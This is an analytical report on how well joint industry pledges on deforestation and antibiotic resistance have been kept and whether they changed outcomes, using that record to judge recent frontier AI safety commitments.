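# Collective corporate pledges on antibiotics and deforestation, and what their record predicts for frontier AI commitments

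## What did the companies promise, and what would count as keeping a promise?

A collective pledge is a public promise that several companies make jointly, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Brazil's soy traders pledged in 2006 to stop buying beans from newly cleared parts of the Amazon. Food manufacturers and supermarkets followed with promises about palm oil, beef and paper, and in 2016 drug companies promised to help slow the spread of bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill. Since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have made joint promises about testing and controlling what they build. Most of the deadlines on the forest and antibiotic pledges passed years ago, so researchers can check the results, but the AI pledges are much newer.

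The older pledges address what economists call a commons problem, in which each user of a shared resource gains by overusing it while the harm is spread across everyone. Antibiotics are such a resource. A course of treatment kills the susceptible bacteria in a patient or an animal, but the few that can withstand the drug survive, multiply and spread to others. The patient recovers and the manufacturer makes a sale, but the treatment adds slightly to antimicrobial resistance (AMR), the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. That added resistance mostly harms people who had no part in the transaction.

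Forests work the same way. A farmer who clears a field for soy keeps the income from the crop, while the whole world loses the carbon store and the species that lived there. The farmer's share of that loss is far too small to outweigh the income. The UN Climate Summit's *New York Declaration on Forests*, a 2014 pledge, put forest loss at 13 million hectares a year and attributed roughly half of global deforestation to commodities such as soy, palm oil, beef and paper.

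A company that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage and leaves the resource to its rivals, which is the main argument for promising jointly. The Consumer Goods Forum, an association of manufacturers and retailers, wrote that deforestation "defies solving alone, whether as a country or a company". Outside pressure usually prompts the promise. *Soy traders agree to protect Amazon forest* (Herro) reports that in the months before the traders' promise, Greenpeace published a report on soy and the Amazon, and McDonald's and other food retailers decided to stop selling chicken fed on soy from there. Reuters' *Brazil Soy Industry Boycotts Beans From the Amazon* (2006) described the traders as "bowing to pressure from activist groups". Fear of regulation is harder to document because few companies would announce it as their motive, but the circumstances sometimes suggest it. *Trump's AI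 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the latest AI pledge made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures, with a vague reference to laws that might come later.

### The pledges and their wording

| Date | Pledge | Signatories | Promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Amazon soy moratorium | Members of two Brazilian trade associations, including Cargill, ADM, Bunge, Dreyfus and Amaggi | Not to trade soy from newly cleared Amazon land | From the October 2006 planting, for two years |
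| 2010 | Consumer Goods Forum resolution | Board of an association of about 400 companies | To help achieve zero net deforestation | 2020 |
| September 2014 | New York Declaration on Forests | 155 endorsers, 34 of them companies | To halve the loss of natural forest, then strive to end it; to help rid farm commodities of deforestation | 2020 for halving and for commodities; 2030 for ending |
| January 2016 | Davos Declaration on AMR | 85 companies and nine associations | More careful use of antibiotics, more research, wider access | None |
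| September 2016 | Industry Roadmap on AMR | 13 drug companies | Cleaner manufacturing, appropriate use, wider access, open research | 2020, with some steps due in 2017 and 2018 |
| July 2023 | White House AI commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight commitments, including security tests before release | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 AI developers | To publish a safety framework for severe risks and adhere to it | AI summit in France, February 2025 |
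| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (SpaceX) | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, board oversight | None at signing; in December the companies agreed to dates of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

The wording of a pledge decides whether anyone can later show that a signatory broke it. In Abiove and Anec's *Announcement [Brazil]* (2006), the associations of Brazil's vegetable-oil makers and grain exporters pledged "to not trade soya" from land in the Amazon biome cleared after the day of the announcement. Any purchase of such soy by a trader would therefore break the pledge. FoodIngredientsFirst's *Soy Giants to Boycott Soy From Deforested Land* (2006) named the large traders taking part, so campaigners knew which companies to watch. Renewals extended the two-year pledge until Abiove and the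 companies withdrew in January 2026, as the business newspaper Valor International reported.

The resolution of the Consumer Goods Forum is much looser. Its board members pledged to "mobilise resources" within their own companies towards a goal of zero net deforestation by 2020, and a company could fairly say it had done so after appointing two staff and holding a workshop. The word "net" loosens the pledge further, because new planting in one place can offset clearing in another. The members had considerable buying power, with a combined revenue of over $2.8 trillion according to Mongabay's *Consumer goods industry announces goal of zero deforestation in Cancun* (2010). The New York Declaration spread responsibility even more widely. UNEP (2014), the United Nations' environment programme, counted 155 endorsers at the launch, and IISD (2014), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations,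 listed 27 countries and 34 companies among them, along with indigenous organisations and campaign groups. They committed collectively to "doing our part", so missing the global goal would not mean that any particular endorser had broken its word.

The drug companies began with a statement of intent. AMR Review's *Declaration by the Pharmaceutical, Biotechnology and Diagnostics Industries on Combating Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016) records that signatories could withdraw at any time, and that they asked governments to pay for antibiotics in ways that depend less on the volume sold. Eight months later, a smaller group of 13 companies went further and made four commitments to deliver by 2020, according to IFPMA's *Leading Pharmaceutical Companies Present Industry Roadmap to Combat Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016), a press release from the industry's international federation. Some clauses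 in the *Industry Roadmap for Progress on Combating Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016) have their own deadlines. For example, the companies were to examine their promotional activities by the end of 2017 and help set targets for antibiotic concentrations in factory discharge by 2020. But they also wrote that "the precise endpoints are not yet defined in all cases".

The AI pledges show a similar mixture. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists eight commitments by seven companies, and the list in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) begins with security testing before deployment and sharing information about risks. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories made a promise that is easier to verify. Each agreed to publish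 a safety framework, which sets out the company's own rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. The signatories also committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below set thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so how strict this promise is depends on the company's framework.

The 2026 Accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it had no dates until December. The new dates cover the appointment of an internal team and an outside auditor, and minimum standards for internal controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. For board oversight, the companies "aim to" hold a committee meeting by the end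 of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### Compliance, additionality and outcome

People who ask whether a pledge "worked" may be asking about compliance, additionality or outcome. Compliance is whether a signatory did what it pledged. Additionality is the part of a change that would not have happened without the pledge. The outcome is what happened to the underlying problem, such as the hectares of forest cleared or the number of new drugs in development.

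A company can keep a promise without changing what it does. One clause of the *Industry Roadmap* commits the signatories to "continue to share the surveillance data we generate" with public health bodies. A company that was already sharing its data before 2016 could keep this promise by doing nothing new. The signatories said that work was already under way on most of the Roadmap.

The soy moratorium shows how additionality and outcome can differ. In the *Joint statement in defence of the Amazon Soya Moratorium*, its supporters called it decisive in reducing Amazon deforestation. They reported that soy covered 7.28 million hectares of the Amazon biome in 2022, of which only about 250,000 hectares, some 3%, were on land cleared after the pact's cutoff date. (Even those fields need not be breaches, since a trader outside the agreement may have bought the crop.) But they also reported that yearly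 deforestation in the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna that the moratorium did not cover, had overtaken that in the Amazon. If the supporters are right about the moratorium's effect, a pledge can make a real difference in the area it covers while the wider problem continues elsewhere.

Deforestation can also fall for reasons other than a company pledge. UNEP reported in 2014 that deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon had fallen by 75% since 2004. That decline began two years before the soy traders made their pledge, so the moratorium cannot account for all of it. A bad outcome doesn't prove that signatories broke their promises, either. A progress report on the New York Declaration called its 2020 goals "impossible" to achieve, according to Earthsight's *New York Declaration to halve global forest loss ‘impossible’ to achieve*, but total forest loss cannot show which companies kept their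 promises. If commodities cause about half of deforestation, the other half would have remained even if every commodity company had stopped causing any.

### Coverage, leakage and cut-off dates

How much compliance can change an outcome depends first on coverage, the share of the relevant market or activity that signatories control. Zero-deforestation commitments are companies' promises not to produce or buy goods from land cleared of forest after a stated date. *Designing effective and equitable zero-deforestation supply chain policies* (Grabs, Cammelli and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that these commitments covered 83% of palm oil refining capacity in Southeast Asia, and in Brazil about 60% of soy exports and 85% of beef exports.

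Market-share figures can overstate or understate a pledge's reach. A share of exports leaves out everything that Brazilians eat themselves, and Grabs and colleagues noted that buyers without commitments remained in all the sectors they analysed, particularly buyers serving domestic consumers or the Global South. On a remote frontier, though, a single company may be the only buyer within reach, so its refusal to buy can have more effect than its national market share suggests. In AI, some gaps are visible in the signatory lists. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 and 2024 but are not among the six companies in the 2026 Accord, and Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese developer to sign at Seoul.

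When a pledge has incomplete coverage, harm can move to places, products or buyers outside it instead of ending, a problem known as leakage. Grabs and colleagues argued that farmers whom committed buyers turn away are likely to go on clearing forest, even if they must accept a lower price or travel further to sell. Ingram, Behagel and colleagues (2020), in *The outcomes of deforestation-free commodity value chain approaches*, a review for the Dutch environmental assessment agency, concluded that tracing schemes and moratoria had prevented deforestation in specific locations but had also created leakage that became evident only in retrospect.

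Grabs and colleagues distinguished a pledge's effects on a company's own suppliers, on all producers in a region, and on the commodity worldwide. A trader can clean up its own supply chain quickly by dropping every farm that has recently cleared forest. If those farmers sell to another trader instead, the region loses as much forest as before. And if the whole region stops clearing while demand stays the same, higher prices may encourage producers on another continent to clear forest. A company can therefore report truthfully that its own supply chain is free of recent clearing even if total deforestation worldwide has not changed.

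A pledge of this kind also needs a cut-off date, after which newly cleared land makes a product unacceptable. The soy traders first chose the day of their announcement, 24 July 2006. Abiove's *Soy Moratorium* gives the later date of 22 July 2008, which matches the baseline in Brazil's forest law. A field cleared in 2007 was off limits under the first date and acceptable under the second, so the change made some soy compliant without preventing any clearing. A cut-off date is different from a deadline. The Consumer Goods Forum's resolution had a deadline of 2020 but no cut-off date, so a landowner who expected buyers to become strict in 2020 had, if anything, a reason to clear land sooner.

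### How to tell whether a pledge made a difference

Additionality is the hardest of these things to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pledge. Many of the better studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group under a pledge with the change in a similar group outside it.

Take two invented districts. In the first, where every trader signs a pledge, farmers cleared 100 square kilometres of forest in the year before it and 60 in the year after. In the second, where nobody signs, they cleared 80 and then 70. Looking only at the first district, one would credit the pledge with a fall of 40. But clearing also fell by 10 where there was no pledge, perhaps because soy prices dropped everywhere. Subtracting one change from the other gives the estimate:

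(60 − 100) − (70 − 80) = −30

By this calculation, the pledge prevented 30 square kilometres of clearing. This assumes that without a pledge both districts would have followed the same trend, so clearing in the first would also have fallen by 10, to 90. If the government had sent extra forest police to the first district only, and their patrols had cut clearing by a further 25, to 65, the pledge would have prevented only 5. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed the same trend in earlier years. This makes the assumption more believable but cannot prove it, because the groups may diverge for some other reason just as the pledge begins.

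Leakage causes a separate error. Suppose that 5 of the 70 square kilometres in the second district were cleared by farmers whom the pledge had driven out of the first. Without them, clearing in the second district would have fallen to 65, a drop of 15, so the pledge's estimated effect on the first district shrinks from 30 to 25. Subtracting the 5 that moved leaves a net reduction of 20, two-thirds of the original estimate. The effect is also harder to estimate once nearly every company has signed, because few remain for comparison.

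Most of the evidence on pledges is weaker than this. The weakest is companies' own reporting, which Grabs and colleagues treated as a best case. It often measures promises instead of results. The Consumer Goods Forum (2013) reported as progress that more than 70% of the 50 board companies for which the issue was relevant had public, time-bound targets on deforestation, but that figure doesn't measure how many hectares of forest were saved or lost.

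An outside scorecard is better because someone other than the company chooses the questions and gives the marks, but the information may still come from the companies. Grabs and colleagues graded the policies of 20 large traders and processors against 13 criteria, working largely from the companies' own policies and progress reports.

Physical measurement, such as satellite images of cleared land or tests of the antibiotic concentration in a factory's waste water, ranks higher. It also matters who does the checking. Brazil's large meatpackers check their suppliers against government deforestation maps, whereas palm oil companies also run complaint systems that rely on villagers or campaign groups to notice and report breaches. Measurement can establish an outcome, and sometimes compliance, but not what caused either.

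Only a causal study with a credible comparison group addresses additionality, meaning whether a pledge changed what would have happened without it. A poor causal study can still mislead more than a careful set of satellite maps. Causal studies of corporate deforestation pledges were scarce when Ingram and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2020. They found that most approaches other than certification and government regulation had received little study, and they attributed the gap for corporate pledges partly to missing reporting systems and partly to how new the pledges were.

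## How often do joint industry pledges lead to measurable change?

Researchers studying voluntary corporate pledges, in industries from packaging to chemicals, have mostly tried to count how many promises companies keep. A much smaller number of programmes provide evidence on whether pledges led to changes that would not have happened anyway, and that evidence is less encouraging.

### Two large counts

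The broadest review of voluntary schemes is *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the British bird conservation charity RSPB. Its researchers searched the web for schemes in any sector and found enough information to assess 161, including recycling agreements, energy-saving programmes and advertising codes. They rated each on up to three criteria. A scheme scored low on achievement if it met half or fewer of its targets, or if half or fewer of its members complied. It scored low on ambition if its targets matched business as usual or fell short of the public goal, and low on uptake if no more than half of the industry took part.

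| Question | Share of the 161 schemes assessed | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the scheme reach its targets? | 91% | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| Were the targets ambitious? | 30% | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| Did enough of the industry join? | 52% | 57% | 20% | 23% |

Eighty-two percent of the schemes scored low on at least one question. This figure understates how many were weak, because a scheme could avoid a low score by leaving no information on its weak points. Only 16% of the schemes, or about 26, left enough information to be scored on all three questions, and all but one of those scored low on at least one.

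Governments helped to design or run about two-thirds of these schemes, so most were not pure industry pledges. Of the industry-led schemes, 73% scored low on achievement, compared with 60% of those with government involvement, a gap that could be due to chance. Of the schemes accompanied by regulation, financial incentives or a threat of regulation, 34% avoided any low mark, compared with 8% of the rest. RSPB called this second comparison indicative only, and the 8% figure covers some schemes for which the researchers found no information about such pressure.

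The charity campaigns for strong environmental law, which is a reason to read its scores with some care. But it accepted press releases and companies' own reports as evidence, which probably raised the schemes' scores. For the vast majority of schemes, it could not tell whether the scheme had caused any of the changes it observed.

Companies did much better in a second count. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies made these promises individually, not collectively, but they shared a deadline and set numerical targets, which averaged a cut of about 24%. By their own reports, 633 companies (61%) reached their targets and 88 (9%) failed. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets before the final results were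 due, without having met them.

Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of the companies whose targets disappeared. When 2020 arrived, its financial statements did not mention the old target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

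The success rate depends heavily on how one counts these missing targets. Among companies that reported a final result, 633 of 721 (88%) succeeded. If every missing target counts as a failure, the rate falls to 61%. Jiang and colleagues could check some of the missing targets against the companies' disclosed emissions, and found that 63% of those companies would have failed. If the same share applied to all 320 missing targets, about 118 would have succeeded, and the overall rate would be 72%.

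Companies also seem to have faced few consequences for missing a target. Only three of the 88 failures received any media coverage, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. The researchers found no significant reaction from investors or rating agencies to failed targets in general. Announcing a target, however, had earned companies better environmental scores, so a company could gain from a promise whether or not it intended to keep it.

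### Responsible Care

Neither count measures how much companies would have done without a promise. Researchers have studied that question most closely in the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

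The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

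In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a government inventory of the toxic chemical releases that American factories must report. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so they first weighted each release by its toxicity. For facility *i* in year *t*, total emissions were

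E(i,t) = Σ w(c) × e(c,i,t)

where e is the number of pounds of chemical *c* released and w is its toxicity weight. The weights came from the government's thresholds for reporting accidental spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

Large factories also pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions E* that one would expect from a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry that year. The difference was its relative emissions:

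RE(i,t) = E(i,t) − E*(i,t)

A positive figure meant a facility was dirtier than its peers. Each firm's score was the average of these figures across its facilities, with larger ones given more weight. The study measured how much that score improved from one year to the next.

King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less secure, because the gap was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms. But that method can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement.

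Meanwhile the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Lenox attributed the long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), so the fall alone doesn't show that Responsible Care worked. The programme might still have helped indirectly. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, and one explanation King and Lenox offered was that Responsible Care had drawn outside attention to the companies that stayed out. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its effect.

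A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reported a worse result, using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that Responsible Care membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this amounts to nearly four years of lost progress. Because firms choose whether to join, the study used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. One was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the old association members did not differ from other firms in another way that affected pollution, which nobody can fully verify.

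The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which found that members had fewer accidents. The industry later tightened the programme and made outside certification mandatory from 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents.

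### Other programmes

Responsible Care is only one programme, and its results might be unusual. In a 2008 meta-analysis described by RSPB, Darnall and Sides pooled the results of nine studies of American voluntary environmental programmes. They concluded that participants did not improve their environmental performance significantly more than non-participants.

A newer and much larger meta-analysis suggests that this average hides differences between programmes. In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve their participants' environmental performance. The two results are compatible, since a few strict programmes could work while the typical one achieves little. Many of these programmes certify individual firms or have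 government sponsors, though, so neither result applies directly to a collective pledge.

Estimates can conflict even for a single programme. The US government's 33/50 programme invited companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals, first by 33% and then by 50%. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) cites a 1999 study that found significant reductions due to the programme. It also cites a 2007 reply by Vidovic and Khanna, who argued that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time that affected all companies.

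### Why no single success rate is sound

Companies can meet more of their pledges by promising less. Members of the International Food and Beverage Alliance, a group of multinationals, promised to restrict their advertising to children. Monitors hired by the alliance reported compliance above 90%, but the RSPB noted that children's exposure to marketing for unhealthy products had fallen only slightly. The pledges typically defined children's television as programmes with 35–50% of the audience under 12, so a family show watched by millions of children could fall outside them. Many smaller food companies had not signed.

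Vague pledges are even easier to keep. A company that promises only to "support" healthier eating can keep its word by listing projects already under way. In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies made voluntary pledges on problems such as obesity and alcohol abuse. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of Physicians and the British Heart Foundation declined to take part and objected that the pledges were too vague.

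Failed promises are also harder to find than successful ones. A scheme that collapses early may never publish a report, so reviewers will miss it. RSPB suspected that better schemes were more likely to have a detailed published assessment. Jiang and colleagues excluded companies that had stopped reporting to their data source altogether, because they thought outside business events probably explained most of those cases. If some had left to avoid admitting failure, even the 61% rate is too high.

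Who signs a pledge also affects how much it changes. *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* describes research from industrialised countries suggesting that some programmes fail because they mainly attract plants that have already invested in pollution control and can meet the standard without doing more. In Responsible Care, by contrast, dirtier firms were more likely to take part. Researchers therefore cannot apply one standard correction for selection to every pledge. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set climate targets later tended to have worse environmental records than the first to set them, so early results may also be a poor guide to later ones.

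Researchers disagree about what a pledge is supposed to achieve. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry, and found that this harm shrank after the industry set up a body to regulate itself. That was a success for companies worried about their shared reputation, whether or not pollution fell. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* notes that supporters and opponents sometimes draw opposite conclusions about the same programme, partly because the information is so poor.

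### Ten pledges with three success rates

An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Some companies in each of ten industries pledge to cut their emissions by 10% in five years. In every industry, the signatories initially produce half of the emissions and similar companies that did not sign produce the other half, so the industry's percentage cut is the average of the two groups' percentage cuts.

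| Number of pledges | Cut by signatories | Cut by similar outsiders | Cut for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Under the compliance test, a pledge succeeds if its signatories cut emissions by at least 10%. The signatories in the first three rows did so, which gives seven successes out of ten.

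The additionality test assumes that signatories would otherwise have cut emissions by as much as outsiders did. On that assumption, the four pledges in the first row made no difference, because signatories and outsiders both cut emissions by 12%. Four other pledges pass: one with a 20% cut, two with cuts of 12% against 2% for outsiders, and one with a cut of 8% against 2%. Signatories broke the last of these pledges, but it still led to some additional reduction in emissions.

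For the outcome test, suppose that the public needs each industry as a whole to cut emissions by 10%. Five industries do so, four of them without help from their pledge. Only one of the ten pledges passes all three tests.

The success rate is therefore 70%, 40% or 50%, even though nobody disputes the measurements. If the three groups of companies that missed their targets stop reporting, a reviewer who counts only published results will find that seven out of seven pledges were kept.

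### The range the studies support

In the large counts, compliance ranges from about a quarter to three-fifths. Of the schemes that RSPB could assess, 23% met more than three-quarters of their targets or reached a similar rate of compliance. In comparison, 61% of companies reported meeting their 2020 climate targets, when targets that disappeared are counted as failures. The 61% is probably too optimistic for a loosely worded joint pledge, because those companies set their own numerical goals and reported on them for years.

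None of these studies provides a comparable rate for how often pledges cause improvements that would not have happened otherwise. The average effect in the older pooled studies was too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimates for Responsible Care range from fewer accidents to 15.9% more pollution. If we know only that an industry has made a joint pledge, the companies are therefore much more likely to report having kept it than the pledge is to cause a measurable improvement.

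## Did drug companies keep their 2016 promises on antibiotics?

In 2016, drug companies pledged to develop new antibiotics, make them available to more people, discourage unnecessary use and control the waste from antibiotic factories. Because the same signatories made all four promises, the results can be compared unusually directly. Ten years later, the waste pledge has led to discharge limits, audits and certificates, but most of the large companies have cut their antibiotic research.

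### The clauses

Companies and associations from 18 countries joined the first pledge, the Davos Declaration of January 2016, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical industry calls on governments to help tackle antimicrobial resistance*. Much of it consists of requests to governments. The more specific *Industry Roadmap for Progress on Combating Antimicrobial Resistance* followed in September. Its launch announcement referred to 13 companies, but the published text lists 14.

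| Clause | Declaration | Roadmap | Dates | Reliance on governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Invest in new antibiotics, vaccines and diagnostics | Promote new incentives; collaborate on shared scientific problems and clinical trials | None | Heavy: companies wanted payments that do not depend on sales volume |
| Access | Support affordable access at all levels of income | Find supply bottlenecks; develop new business models; help reduce counterfeits | None | Heavy: the new models must give companies "an adequate return" |
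| Appropriate use | Antibiotics only for patients who need them | Review promotion and end what conflicts with careful use; keep sharing data on resistance; help curb sales without prescription | End of 2017, for the review of promotion | Partial: none for promotion |
| Factory waste | Support measures to reduce pollution | Review factories and suppliers; agree a common framework; set discharge limits; show that supply chains comply | 2018 to start applying the framework; 2020 for the limits | Little |

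Neither document commits the companies to a specific amount of money or number of new drugs, patients or countries. The Declaration's only schedule is for a review of the document every two years, and signatories were free to withdraw.

The research clause is weaker than it looks. In the Declaration, the companies said they were investing in new treatments but did not say how much they would invest in future. The Roadmap's introduction repeats a general commitment "to invest in R&D", but none of the Roadmap's specific actions requires a company to fund its own research. The first action under the research heading is to "progress incentives, such as lump-sum payments", so a company could keep part of the promise by lobbying for payments to itself.

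### Two monitors

The industry set up its own monitor, the AMR Industry Alliance, in 2017. The consultancy SustainAbility surveyed the members for the Alliance's 2018 report, *Tracking Progress to Address AMR*, and 36 of 101 companies answered. All 11 large research companies took part, but 52 of the 69 biotechnology companies did not. The report's percentages therefore cover only the companies that answered.

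Participation in the survey for the AMR Industry Alliance's *2020 Progress Report* improved to 65 of 91 members, including every large research company and every generic manufacturer. Members were by then required to answer, according to the Alliance's *Progress Report* page, yet 26 did not. The Alliance paid the research institute RAND Europe to carry out the 2023 survey. The Alliance publishes its survey results mainly as totals for the whole group, so readers usually cannot tell which members kept their promises.

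The second monitor is the Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit that grades named companies. It published its Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark in 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2026. The *2026 Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark* covered 25 companies: seven large research-based companies, ten makers of generic drugs and eight small or medium-sized developers. The foundation graded the large companies on research, manufacturing, and access and careful use. It graded the generic makers on everything except research, and the small and medium-sized developers only on research.

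The Foundation's funders include the British government and two investment firms, and it also assesses companies that didn't sign the pledges. James Anderson, who chairs the Alliance, sits on its expert review committee, so it is not wholly independent of the industry. It also depends on companies for much of its information. MSD (known as Merck & Co. in North America) gave it no unpublished information and scored 19%. The Indian generic maker Alkem also withheld data and scored 14%. These low scores partly reflect how little the companies disclosed.

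Neither monitor estimates what the companies would have done without the pledges, so any conclusion about additionality has to rest on indirect evidence.

### Why new antibiotics lose money

The maker of a new blood-pressure drug hopes that millions of people will take it for years. A new antibiotic has much poorer sales prospects because patients take it for only days or weeks. Doctors also try to save it for infections that older, cheaper drugs cannot cure, since every course gives bacteria another chance to adapt. Appropriate use, which the companies promised to support, therefore reduces the revenue that could pay for the research they also promised.

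A company can therefore succeed in developing an antibiotic and still fail as a business. Achaogen, an American signatory of the Declaration, won approval in the United States for its antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. The Indian company Cipla now owns the global rights. According to the Access to Medicine Foundation, Cipla has not registered the drug in any more of the low- and middle-income countries covered by the Benchmark since 2021.

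The companies asked for a pull incentive, a reward for bringing a useful drug to market that doesn't depend on how much of it they sell. For example, a company might need $60 million a year from an antibiotic to justify developing it. If 2,000 patients a year need the drug and each course costs $6,000, the company earns $12 million. It could close the gap by persuading doctors to treat five times as many patients, but this would speed up resistance. If governments instead pay fixed annual fees totaling $60 million, the company earns the same whether doctors treat 500 patients or 5,000, so it has no reason to encourage overuse.

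Britain has gone furthest with this idea. Its National Health Service formally adopted a subscription model in May 2024, paying fixed annual fees for access to certain new antimicrobials. The Access to Medicine Foundation lists Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol among the drugs available under these contracts. In December 2025, the European Union provisionally agreed on a different reward, a transferable exclusivity voucher. A company that develops a new antibiotic could use the voucher to extend the market protection of another, more profitable drug. Patients and health systems would then pay for the antibiotic indirectly, because cheaper copies of the other drug would arrive later.

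These measures came more than eight years after the companies asked for them. In the Alliance's first survey, half of the large research companies active in the field said they would probably reduce their investment if no new incentives appeared, and companies did reduce it.

### The retreat from research

The AMR Industry Alliance itself reported that by January 2020, Novartis, Sanofi and AstraZeneca had left antibiotic research, and Achaogen and another biotechnology company, Melinta, had gone bankrupt. All five had signed the Declaration, and the three large companies had also signed the Roadmap. Johnson & Johnson, which signed both, ended its research on vaccines and infectious diseases in 2023, apart from some remaining projects.

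The spending figures also suggest a decline, although they are less reliable. In the first survey, 22 companies reported investing at least $2 billion in 2016. In the second, 56 companies reported about $1.6 billion for 2018. The Alliance warned against a direct comparison because the methods and the participants had changed. Adding 34 companies should have raised the total if nothing else had changed, so the lower figure probably reflects some real cuts, but their size is unknown.

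The Benchmark provides better evidence because it counts each company's projects. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Sustained involvement in R&D from large pharma companies* reports that in 2021 several large companies had expanded their pipelines since the previous Benchmark, Pfizer by five projects and GSK by four. But by 2026 the number of projects at large companies had fallen 35%, from 92 to 60.

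Some of this fall could reflect a change in the companies assessed, since the Foundation assessed eight large companies in 2021 and seven in 2026, when it no longer included Novartis. We can check this because the Foundation gives project numbers for GSK and Pfizer in both years, and the 2021 figures for three other companies can be calculated from their 2026 totals and percentage declines.

| Company | Projects in 2021 | Projects in 2026 |
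|---|---|---|
| GSK | 31 | 30 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 14 | 5 |
| MSD | 13 | 2 |
| Pfizer | 13 | 8 |
| Sanofi | 6 | 3 |
| These five together | 77 | 48 |
| All other large companies assessed | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 92 | 60 |

The five companies in the table lost 29 projects between them, a fall of 38%, out of the 32 lost overall. If the other two companies in the 2026 edition, Otsuka and Shionogi, did not expand, Novartis had at most three of the 92 projects in the 2021 count, and removing it would still leave a fall of about 33%. The change of companies therefore explains very little of the fall. Without GSK, the other four companies went from 46 projects to 18, a fall of 61%.

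Other changes in counting may matter more. The 2026 edition includes only projects aimed at microbes on the World Health Organization's latest priority lists, from 2022 and 2024, so some projects that counted in 2021 may no longer qualify. Projects also leave the pipeline when they succeed. Neither is likely to explain a drop as large as MSD's, from 13 projects to two.

Counting projects also gives a new type of drug the same weight as a children's dose of an old one. The Foundation found that only three of the seven large companies, GSK, Otsuka and Shionogi, were still developing innovative antimicrobials, such as drugs from a new chemical class or with a new target in the microbe. The other four were working on vaccines or adapting existing medicines. Most of Johnson & Johnson's remaining projects adapt bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug first approved in 2012.

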